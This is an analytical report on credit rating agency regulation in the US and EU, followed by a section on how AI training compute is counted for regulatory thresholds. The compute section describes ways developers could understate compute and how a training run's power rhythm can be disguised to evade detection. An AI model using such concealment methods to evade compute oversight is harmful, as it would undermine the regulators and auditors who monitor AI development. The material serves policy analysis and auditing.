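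The SEC accused S&P of publicly describing one method for the 2011 deals while using a looser one. S&P settled in January 2015, two weeks before its much larger settlement with the Justice Department. It accepted a one-year suspension from rating this type of commercial mortgage bond and paid $77 million to the SEC and two state attorneys general, according to a related item in Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Charges Egan-Jones Ratings and Sean Egan*. This happened after Dodd-Frank passed and while the agencies were under intense public criticism.

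### Private ratings for insurers

State regulators coordinate their insurance rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC assigns each bond a designation that determines how much capital an insurer must hold against it. Since 2004 it has usually copied the designation from an agency's rating instead of analysing the bond itself. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 152,000 securities received their designations this way in 2024. Insurers can therefore still hold less capital against a bond with a better rating, as banks could before 2008.

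A growing share of these ratings is private, meaning that the agency gives them only to the issuer or to selected investors. Private ratings are common in private credit, where funds and other non-bank lenders lend directly to companies. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), from the securitisation trade group SFA, lists confidentiality and flexibility among the NAIC's reasons why such ratings suit this market. A company may have good reason to keep its finances from competitors, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing a weak rating.

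The SEC cites an NAIC finding that small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80 percent of the private ratings on insurers' investments, and that Egan-Jones and KBRA issue most of them. American life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5 to 12.2 percent of their bonds, according to Swedroe's summary of *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a June 2026 study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi. Insurers owned by private-equity firms held an especially large share.

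Li and colleagues compared privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade to test whether private ratings were inflated. Insurers must record an impairment when they no longer expect a credit loss on a bond to be temporary. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely as publicly rated ones to be impaired within a year. Among speculative-grade bonds from the same company, impairment rates were 4 to 7 percentage points higher for the privately rated ones. The researchers estimate that private ratings understated risk by about 2.5 to 3.3 notches. Lowering them by two notches would have raised insurers' required capital by an average of $4.5 billion a year from 2021 to 2025.

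This is the most direct evidence of inflated ratings so far, and the comparison within companies makes it hard to attribute the result to the kind of firm that borrows privately. But some of the gap may arise because an insurer can sell a troubled public bond before writing it down, whereas a private bond may have no buyer. Private bonds could then show more impairments even if their ratings were equally good.

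Interest rates are an even less reliable guide, because investors demand extra interest on bonds that are hard to sell as well as on bonds that may default. Swedroe's *Market Knows Best* describes a Chicago Federal Reserve working paper by Drexler and Polacek that therefore separates the two effects before assessing whether private ratings are too high.

In its defence, KBRA (2026) reports from its own records that its private and public ratings were almost equally stable over their lifetimes, scoring 96.1 and 96 percent on its measure. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because a rating that starts too high and that nobody revises is perfectly stable. The comparison would also miss any leniency that KBRA applied to both kinds of rating.

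Warnings about private ratings began before these studies appeared. In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the agencies how they managed conflicts of interest, relying on "recent reporting" that some might be inflating ratings (Alternative Credit Investor, *US Senator writes to ratings agencies*, 2025). That October the Financial Times reported that the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, had warned that ratings of private loans may be "systemically" inflated (article listed in a set of reprints by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, 2026). Neither warning proves that an agency changed a rating to please a client.

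### The case of Egan-Jones

Egan-Jones became the centre of the dispute. Its founder, Sean Egan, was a prominent critic of issuer-pays after the crisis, and the firm says most of its business now comes from investors. Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026) reports that the firm rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts. That is roughly 150 deals per analyst, or three a week.

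The most serious accusation against Egan-Jones is that commercial pressure changed its ratings. Michael Brawer, formerly the firm's chief risk officer, alleges that analysts were pressured to alter ratings to win clients, and he sued for wrongful dismissal in 2024. Egan-Jones denies the allegation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Whistleblower Builds Private-Credit Rater of His Own* (2025). Brawer has a commercial interest in the dispute because he has since founded a competing agency. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported from unnamed sources that SEC enforcement lawyers were investigating improper commercial influence at the firm. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the SEC's published orders of March 2026 do not accuse Egan-Jones of inflating ratings.

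The SEC has found less dramatic failings at Egan-Jones. In 2013 the firm consented to an order finding that it had falsely claimed to have rated asset-backed and government securities since 1995, according to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013). A 2022 order found that the firm had wilfully broken the 10 percent rule, and the firm settled without admitting or denying the finding.

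In late 2025 Egan-Jones asked the SEC for an exemption from the same rule because an insurance company had ordered so many ratings before the end of the year that its fees would exceed 10 percent of Egan-Jones's revenue. The SEC refused on 23 March 2026. The commissioners reasoned that the commercial mortgage ratings behind the earlier exemptions had been public, and that most of those deals had more than one rating. Egan-Jones's private ratings usually went only to the client, so nobody else could notice undue influence.

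Egan-Jones objected that there are fewer conflicts when investors pay, and that the decision would stifle competition. The objection about competition has merit, because the rule burdens small agencies far more than large ones. The argument about investors is weaker here. An insurer should want an honest rating because it loses money if a bond fails, but it can also hold less capital for as long as the rating stays high. An agency that depends on such a client therefore has a reason to be lenient, even though no issuer pays it.

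On the same day, the SEC opened proceedings on Egan-Jones's application to resume rating asset-backed and government securities. In its *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026), the SEC questioned whether the firm had the resources to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", but made no finding. Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* that the SEC denied the application on 12 August because it contained inaccurate information about the firm's asset-backed ratings. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to address any concerns and that its existing registrations were unaffected. It could therefore continue to rate companies and insurers. The NAIC still recognised the firm, although Bermuda's regulator had removed it from its list.

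The NAIC has begun to check the ratings it uses. In November 2024 it gave its staff some discretion over designations that rest on agency ratings, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Financial Condition (E) Committee Approves RBC Changes*. It is also developing a framework for testing agencies' ratings against past performance and reviewing individual securities, which could lead to a watchlist. Mayer Brown reports that the working group hoped to adopt the framework before the end of 2026. Agencies whose ratings the NAIC already accepts would normally keep provisional acceptance for 36 months if they supply data and recent examinations contain no materially adverse findings about them.

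Life insurers will also have to hold more capital against risks that a letter grade does not show. From the end of 2026, they will face an extra capital charge of 11.77 percentage points on certain tranches of collateralized loan obligations, the CDOs backed by company loans. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) explains that the charge applies to a tranche with a designation equivalent to BBB− or lower if it makes up 4 percent or less of a deal backed by widely traded loans. The BBB mortgage bonds inside the failed CDOs were similarly thin tranches.

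## What the European Union changed

The European Union regulated the contract between an issuer and its rating agency more strictly than the United States did. It limited how long an agency could rate one kind of bond for the same issuer, required two ratings for structured products and restricted what agencies could charge. It still let issuers choose and pay their agencies.

### Three regulations and one supervisor

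The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) required agencies to register and follow rules on conflicts of interest. One rule made agencies gradually rotate the analysts and committee members assigned to each client, so that staff would not grow too close to the companies they rated. But the same client still paid the agency. The EU later concluded that the rule relied too much on employees resisting their own firm's commercial interests.

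Regulation 513/2011 moved supervision of credit rating agencies to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). From July 2011 ESMA could demand documents, question staff, inspect offices and impose fines, according to EU Monitor, a website that follows EU legislation. The agencies must pay fees that cover the full cost of this supervision, but they can't replace ESMA with a more lenient supervisor.

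The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) addressed how rating agencies are paid and chosen. Its preamble calls the conflict of interest in the issuer-pays model "inherent". Like American examiners, ESMA may not decide whether a rating is right. It can check whether an agency's methods are rigorous and tested against past results, but not whether they are appropriate.

### Rotation and its narrow scope

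When a client must replace the whole agency after four years, rather than just the analyst, the agency cannot win a fifth year of business by being lenient. Article 6b of the 2013 regulation requires this rotation only for re-securitisations, which are bonds backed by other pooled securities, such as CDOs built from RMBS.

The limit applies to each originator, typically the lender behind the underlying loans, because the issuer is usually a legal shell. An agency that signed a contract in January 2014 could rate new re-securitisations of that originator's assets until January 2018. It then could not rate new ones for as long as the contract had lasted, up to four years, though it could keep updating its existing ratings.

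Rotation is not required if at least four agencies each rate more than 10 percent of the originator's outstanding re-securitisations. Agencies with fewer than 50 rating staff, or less than €10 million in annual rating revenue, are also exempt.

EU legislators limited rotation to re-securitisations because it has drawbacks. A first rating takes more work than monitoring an existing one, and frequent changes could make ratings less consistent. A new agency would also have to learn about a company that its predecessor had followed for years. Less of this knowledge is lost with re-securitisations, since each deal is largely unique. Re-securitisations had also performed badly in the crisis and supplied little of banks' funding, so they seemed a reasonable place to start.

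Rotation might also replace an established agency with one that needs clients more. A client paying €1 million a year provides 0.1 percent of revenue for an agency earning €1 billion but 12.5 percent for one earning €8 million. The small agency has more to lose by refusing the client and less existing business to lose if an inaccurate rating damages its reputation. Flynn and Ghent found that new agencies rated American commercial mortgage bonds more generously, which supports this concern, although a new agency can also have a reason to be strict while it builds trust.

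The preamble to the 2013 regulation says that rotation could help new agencies enter the market but would also force them to give up the clients they had won. The exemption for small agencies solves this by letting them keep those clients indefinitely, even though small agencies may depend on their clients the most.

Nobody could observe which effect was stronger. ESMA's *Competition, choice and conflicts of interest in the credit rating industry* (2015) found that no agency had rated a new re-securitisation in the EU since the rule took effect, because the market had not recovered from the crisis. Only Moody's, S&P, Fitch and DBRS had ever rated these bonds there. An issuer that had used three of the four would have only one left when rotation began, but another rule required it to hire two.

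The exemption may also have been unworkable. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, whose members include issuers, agencies and investors, told ESMA that the issuer of a re-securitisation usually has no connection with the originator and so would struggle to find out which agencies rated the originator's other deals.

Of the 62 responses ESMA received, 30 opposed extending rotation to other bonds and three supported it. Issuers and agencies had an obvious interest in opposing it, but all six investors and investor groups that took a position also opposed it. Nobody had experience of the rule yet, but critics predicted higher costs and less consistent ratings. Some also doubted that long relationships made agencies less independent. The European Commission's *alternative tools to external credit ratings* (2016) concluded that it was too early to extend rotation.

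### A second rating and a smaller agency

Since 2013 an issuer that wants a rating for a structured product has had to hire at least two agencies, which must work independently and may not share owners or directors. The second rating is meant to make it harder for one agency to inflate its rating unnoticed. ESMA thought the rule had made little difference, because issuers already tended to hire two. The European Commission was more positive a year later. It noted that more agencies were rating these products, but added that the rule could work only if investors knew about the second rating.

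The value of a second paid opinion is doubtful, since most deals during the mortgage boom already had two ratings. The issuer can still choose two lenient agencies, and each knows that the other wants the same client.

Another provision addresses rating shopping more directly by requiring agencies to disclose every bond submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer then hires another agency. Investors can therefore learn, for example, that three agencies looked at a deal and only two rated it. The rule does not require the third agency to reveal the rating it would have given.

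Article 8d was meant to make issuers less reliant on the largest agencies. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider one with no more than 10 percent of the EU market, and must record a decision not to hire one. This gives issuers more choice, but it can also make ratings more lenient, as appears to have happened when Fitch grew in the United States.

The duty to consider a smaller agency is weak in practice. National regulators are responsible for enforcing it, but the European Commission reported in 2016 that they had not yet fully done so. Smaller agencies told ESMA that few market participants knew about the rule and that a duty to consider and document was unlikely to change whom issuers hired.

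According to a summary of ESMA's first market-share report by Keogh, then a manager at DBRS, 19 of 22 registered groups had less than 10 percent of the market by 2012 revenue. The table compares market shares in 2014, the year after the rule took effect, with those in 2023. The 2014 figures come from the European Commission and the 2023 figures from ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2024).

| Agency | 2014 | 2023 |
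|---|---|---|
| S&P | 40.4% | 47.8% |
| Moody's | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Fitch | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| Three largest together | 91.9% | 90.3% |
| DBRS | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Scope | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The EU total included the British market in 2014 but not in 2023, so even the small fall in the three largest agencies' combined share may not reflect a real change. The shares also include revenue from services such as market forecasts and data analysis, which agencies reported inconsistently, according to ESMA.

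A single EU-wide market share is also a poor guide to which agencies are small. In September 2024 DBRS rated 21.2 percent of outstanding structured instruments with ratings issued in the EU, but it still counted as a small agency under Article 8d. ESMA had warned of this problem in 2015 and recommended separate figures for each country and type of bond.

Scope, a German agency, rated 34.5 percent of outstanding non-financial corporate instruments in ESMA's 2024 data, which include unsolicited ratings, but had less than 2 percent of the market by revenue. Smaller agencies often issue unpaid ratings to prove their quality, which leaves them less money to spend on growth.

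Article 8d remains in use. ESMA published its *CRA Market Share Calculation 2025* in December 2025. The United Kingdom kept the rule after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority is still working to understand how effective the rule is and expects a wider review of British rating law, according to its *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

### Fees and owners

Under the 2013 regulation, an agency's fees must reflect its actual costs and must not discriminate between clients or depend on the rating it gives. Agencies must also report to ESMA what each client pays. These rules are meant to stop clients from buying better ratings.

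A cost-based fee could also give an agency less reason to bend its criteria to keep a client, because it would lose less profit if the client left. If a rating costs €200,000 to produce, an agency that charges €1 million loses €800,000 in profit when the client leaves, while one that charges €250,000 loses €50,000.

WatersTechnology's *Esma Warns Credit Rating Agencies Over Fees* reports that ESMA saw no apparent link between the rating agencies' fees and the cost of producing ratings. More than half of the issuers that responded to ESMA's 2015 consultation said that some of the largest agencies had regularly raised their fees. Insurers complained separately about extra charges for using ratings in their reports to regulators.

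ESMA had trouble enforcing the fee rule because the regulation did not list a breach of it as a specific infringement, and in 2015 it asked for one to be added. The fee increases suggest that most issuers cannot dictate terms to large agencies, though the higher profit gives an agency more reason to keep each client.

The 2013 regulation also bars agencies from tying the pay of analysts, or of the people who approve ratings, to revenue from the companies they rate. The agencies' profits still depend on that revenue.

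Owners can put pressure on an agency without paying it a fee. EU law bars an investor who owns 5 percent or more of one agency from owning 5 percent or more of another, except through diversified funds. Otherwise the same investor could influence both ratings of a structured product, or profit from both agencies when one replaced the other. The law also bars an agency from issuing a new rating for a company that owns 10 percent or more of it. In 2016 the European Commission said these limits were unclear in practice because EU law had no common definition of a shareholder.

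### Lawsuits and fines

Article 35a was meant to make lenient ratings more expensive for agencies. It lets an investor or issuer claim damages if an agency broke the regulation deliberately or through gross negligence, the breach affected a rating, and the claimant lost money as a result. The claimant does not need a contract with the agency, and keeping the rating out of the prospectus, as American agencies did, would not defeat the claim.

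An investor still has a lot to prove. Showing that a rating was inaccurate is not enough, since two competent agencies can reach different results. Much of the evidence is also inside the agency, which courts must take into account. The investor must have relied on the rating reasonably, but the same regulation requires agencies to warn people to rely on ratings only to a limited degree. National law defines terms such as "gross negligence", so the same claim might succeed in one country and fail in another.

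ESMA can fine agencies for misconduct even when no investor sues. The 2013 regulation set fines of €500,000 to €750,000 for failing to manage a conflict of interest. The maximum is less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for an agency that takes in €1 billion a year, and S&P's $1.375 billion American settlement was more than a thousand times larger. The European Commission concluded in 2016 that the possible fines did not deter agencies, especially the large ones. ESMA had already asked for fines that better reflected an agency's revenue.

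ESMA found that the EU's rules had improved the agencies' management and internal controls, but it could not separate the EU rules' effect on the industry from the effects of the crisis or new banking rules.

American law has no equivalent of the EU's rotation rule, compulsory second rating or cost-based fees. The United States went further than the EU, however, in removing ratings from federal rules. The EU aimed to remove them from its financial law by 2020 if it found suitable alternatives, but the European Commission reported in 2016 that nothing available could fully replace them. The Commission also declined to require a different way of paying agencies, because every model it had considered could create conflicts of interest. Most issuers in the EU still choose the agency that rates their bonds and pay its fee.

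## How a training-compute figure is measured and lowered

Developers have to estimate the total number of operations in a training run because no instrument displays it. They can start from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act, accept either method. Both methods are simple multiplications, but people can disagree about which numbers to multiply.

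### Counting from the model's design

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its training data consist of tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. For every token, the chips run the model forwards to make a prediction and then backwards to work out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes about four. Adding them gives the usual formula:

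*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A model with 900 billion parameters and 19.2 trillion training tokens would need about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so the developer should count only the parameters in that part. If the model above used 90 billion of its parameters for each token, training would take a tenth as many operations.

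The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the training texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from the detailed calculation. An error of that size could decide the result for a model close to a threshold, but it hardly matters for one far above it.

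### Counting from the chips

The other method ignores the model and adds up what the hardware did:

*training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation*

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. For language models it is typically between 20 and 60 percent, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

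Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At full speed the chips would perform 2.59 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation the total is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 38 percent it is 0.98 × 10^26. The total reaches a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at about 38.6 percent utilisation.

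The number of chips and the dates of the run are matters of record. Utilisation is harder to establish, because it changes during a run and the developer has to average it. Suppose the 40 percent average already allows for five idle days. An honest engineer could easily make the mistake of also removing those days from the length of the run, which subtracts the stoppage twice and lowers the figure to 0.98 × 10^26.

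Outsiders often have to assume a utilisation rate. The European Commission assumed 50 percent for an image model whose developer had disclosed 200,000 chip-hours of training, and estimated that the training took about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission generally treats models above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, and an assumption of 46 percent would have put this model just below that threshold.

A chip's peak speed also depends on the format of the numbers it calculates with. The speed roughly doubles when a developer moves from 16-bit numbers to shorter, less precise 8-bit ones. A developer that trained in the 8-bit format but used the 16-bit speed in the formula would report about half the real total.

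Erben and colleagues recommend the chip-based method for regulation, mainly because it is simple and developers can use it without revealing secrets such as the size of their training data. But the method counts everything the chips did and cannot separate one training technique from another. It also misses work on chips the developer does not control, such as when the developer pays to have another company's model write training data.

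### What belongs in the total

The EU's threshold applies to cumulative compute. The AI Act's preamble explains that this covers activities meant to improve a model before its release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Pre-training is the long first stage in which the model learns from a very large body of text, and fine-tuning is later training for particular purposes. A developer could reduce its figure by leaving out any of these:

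- the operations other models perform to write synthetic training data
- the training of a teacher model, whose answers the new model learns to imitate
- reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores
- discarded branches, meaning versions that the developer trained and then abandoned
- recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory

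The European Commission thinks training methods change too quickly for a complete list of what to count. Its general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions. The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has a shorter set of rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project.

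The table applies the three sets of rules to an invented project near the EU's threshold. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Activity | Amount | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.5 | Included | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Private synthetic data | 0.8 | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
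| Training the developer's own teacher model | 4.0 | Excluded | Not mentioned | Included |
| Discarded branches | 1.5 | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Recomputation | 2.0 | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Total | 18.0 | 10.5 | 8.5 to 14.5 | 18.0 |

The same project can fall below the threshold, just above it or at nearly twice the threshold without anyone altering a record. The Forum's total is a range because its brief does not mention three of the activities.

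Some of the Commission's exceptions are narrower than they look. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count the compute behind synthetic data that anyone can download, since developers may be unable to tell that data from other public text. A developer may leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, but not the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data. Reinforcement learning also counts, but training a separate model to score the answers does not. The exception for abandoned experiments covers only those whose sole benefit is what the staff learn from them.

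There are reasonable arguments for leaving some compute out of the figure. Recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable, and a discarded branch adds nothing directly to the final parameters. Erben and colleagues treat such experiments as general contributions to the field, much like published research. A developer that runs many experiments for several models would also struggle to divide their compute fairly among the models.

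Casper and colleagues worry more about gaming. Developers often train several versions and release the best, so the abandoned versions contribute to the released one. A developer could also move compute-heavy work into a category the rules exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model used as its teacher. DeepSeek was reporting costs rather than filing a compute figure with a regulator, and Casper and colleagues do not accuse it of falsifying anything. But readers could easily have mistaken the figure for the cost of the whole project.

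Their own rules also have exemptions. A developer need not count open models or data that it obtained free from others. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months, so that it cannot publish a half-finished model and then treat it as free. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not penalise safety work. Erben and colleagues oppose a safety exemption because the same training often makes a model both safer and more capable. On measurement, Erben and colleagues have the stronger case, because the exemption would require an auditor to judge what the training was for as well as how much there was.

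The compute figure for a combined model depends on the counting rule. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission would add these up to 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP, because joining models may combine existing abilities without creating new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way and would reconsider their suggestion if anyone did.

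### Permitted choices and false records

The invented project's developer can report 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU without mentioning its teacher model's training, and an auditor applying the Commission's rules should accept that. Leaving out the private synthetic data as well would reduce the figure to 9.7 × 10^24. The developer might defend this second omission as a different reading of the law, since the European Commission says its guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. That defence would be weak because the Act's preamble names synthetic data, but the developer would not have falsified any record if it disclosed the omission.

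The Commission also allows a margin of error: a developer's estimate must be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported amount. A developer could therefore estimate 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that really used 1.25 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The margin exists because exact figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends, and does not entitle a developer to choose the lowest number in the range. The developer must document its assumptions and uncertainties, but if it chose a low but plausible utilisation rate, it would be hard to prove that it did not believe that rate was correct.

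The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. For the 30,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation, leaving out 4 percent of the operations brings the figure just below 10^26.

A developer can also actually do less training. Models can often give better answers if they spend more computation on each question after release (inference scaling). Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold and the former American one count only training compute. He suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more computation when answering. A certificate showing 10^24 would then be accurate but a poor guide to what the model can do.

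A developer could also lower the figure by falsifying its records. It might omit some of the chips, understate the length of the run or alter the logs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer with its own data centre that claims to use 80 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for training, when the whole facility is training one model. The reported training compute would be a fifth of the real total. A developer could also present one large run as several unrelated smaller ones.

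Labels can blur the line between exploratory research and development of the final model. Staff might label an abandoned version exploratory research even though part of it survives in the final model. They might disagree in good faith about the label, or a manager might choose it for its effect on the total. Casper and colleagues would require developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. A developer could then no longer hide the choice of label inside a single number, though some disputes about labels would remain.

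### Who gains from a low figure

In the EU, a model with a training-compute figure above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, evaluate the model, report incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. An open-source model loses its exemptions from some documentation duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

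A developer that reports a low figure may still face the same duties, because the Commission can impose them on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer above the threshold can also report its figure honestly and argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must comply with the duties while the Commission considers the argument.

American rules generally set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports above that amount until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, also uses it and expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

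The bill's main duties would apply to developers that meet the compute threshold and also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and have an outside auditor check every year whether it follows that framework. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would face a further assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

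These spending tests limit how many developers could benefit from a low figure. The run on 30,000 chips takes 72 million chip-hours, or $144 million at an assumed $2 each. A developer that can afford only one such run may stay below the $1 billion test whatever figure it reports. One that spends several billion dollars has probably trained a model so far above 10^26 FLOP that a small adjustment would not bring the figure below it.

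Leading developers passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP some time ago. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used nearly four times that amount, so Meta would have had to hide about three-quarters of the operations to fall below the threshold. In July 2024 the AI company xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40 percent utilisation, that cluster would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Developers of this size would have to falsify their records on a large scale to fall below today's thresholds, whereas a company near a threshold might need only a favourable assumption.

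A legal cap on training compute would change this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A developer that reported a figure above the cap would not be allowed to train the model, so even the largest companies would have a strong reason to report less.

The European Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. When the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold as the cutoff, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

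The company can therefore benefit from a low figure for its own work or a high one for the original model. A modification that uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is 37 percent of an original at 3 × 10^25, but only 32 percent of one at 3.4 × 10^25. An auditor who watches only for figures that are too low would miss an overstated figure for the original. When it issued the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to be large enough for this to matter.

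Developers sometimes want to publicize how much computing power they have, because large clusters can impress investors, customers and possible recruits. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Such an announcement makes it harder for a company to claim later that it had little computing power. The company could still truthfully report a low training figure for one model, though, because the announcement covers the chips it owns and not how much it used them for that model.

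### Evidence that could expose a false figure

None of the threshold rules reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has an independent technical way to verify a reported figure. An auditor would have to compare several kinds of evidence, many of which the developer controls.

The easiest check is to calculate the figure with both formulas and compare the results. In the earlier example, the design-based formula and the chip-based formula at 40 percent utilisation both give 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer claimed 20 percent utilisation, the chip-based figure would be half the design-based one, and the auditor could ask why. At 38 percent, the two would differ by only 5 percent. Erben and colleagues report that the methods can disagree by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.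 An auditor with the real inputs should be able to make a much closer comparison. But a developer could still make the formulas agree by falsifying the chip records and the amount of training data consistently.

Chip purchases set an upper limit on the computing those chips could have done. 30,000 of these chips can perform at most 2.59 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, so a larger claim would have to be false. Invoices can also reveal chips that the developer left out of its account, but they do not show whether those chips trained the model, served customers or sat in storage. Rented chips would not appear among the purchases. Regulators could map large clusters from company reports, sales records and satellite images, but a high cut-off for inclusion could leave out a cluster of this size. The revoked American order required reports on clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per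 second, and the 30,000 chips reach only 3 × 10^19.

Cloud bills are more useful when an independent company supplies the chips. They record how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and the cloud company can often tell from the network connections whether the chips could have worked together on one large run. Erben and colleagues caution that such data give only an upper limit on a training run's compute unless the auditor combines them with more detailed measurements. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies, and the records are less independent if the developer and the cloud company are closely linked. Cloud companies may refuse to disclose customers' data unless the law requires it.

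Auditors can use electricity records to check claims about the number of chips. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.2 kilowatts. Running 30,000 of them for 100 days would take about 86,000 megawatt-hours, compared with 58,000 for 20,000 chips. An auditor would notice if a developer left a third of the chips at a dedicated site out of its count. But an auditor could not reliably use a monthly total to distinguish 38 from 40 percent utilisation, or training from work for customers.

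More detailed power readings may help with the second problem. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations with no attempt at concealment, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

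An operator could disguise the rhythm by greatly varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well, which would raise the true total further above a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, not readings from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false alarm. Their method could expose a developer that described training as customer service, but it does not count operations.

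The developer's own logs are the most detailed evidence. They can show when each chip ran, how busy it was and which job it was doing, so they are the best source for settling an honest dispute about utilisation. They are also the easiest evidence to falsify. The volume of logs is another difficulty, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half-hour. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept averages, which are easier to check but could conceal a missing period. If a chip runs two jobs at once, its utilisation figure does not show how much belongs to each.

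Recomputation creates another gap in the logs, because chips that repeat some calculations to save memory perform more operations than the declared training strictly needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could hide other training in the difference. An auditor who agrees to exclude recomputation from the training-compute figure therefore still needs to measure it.

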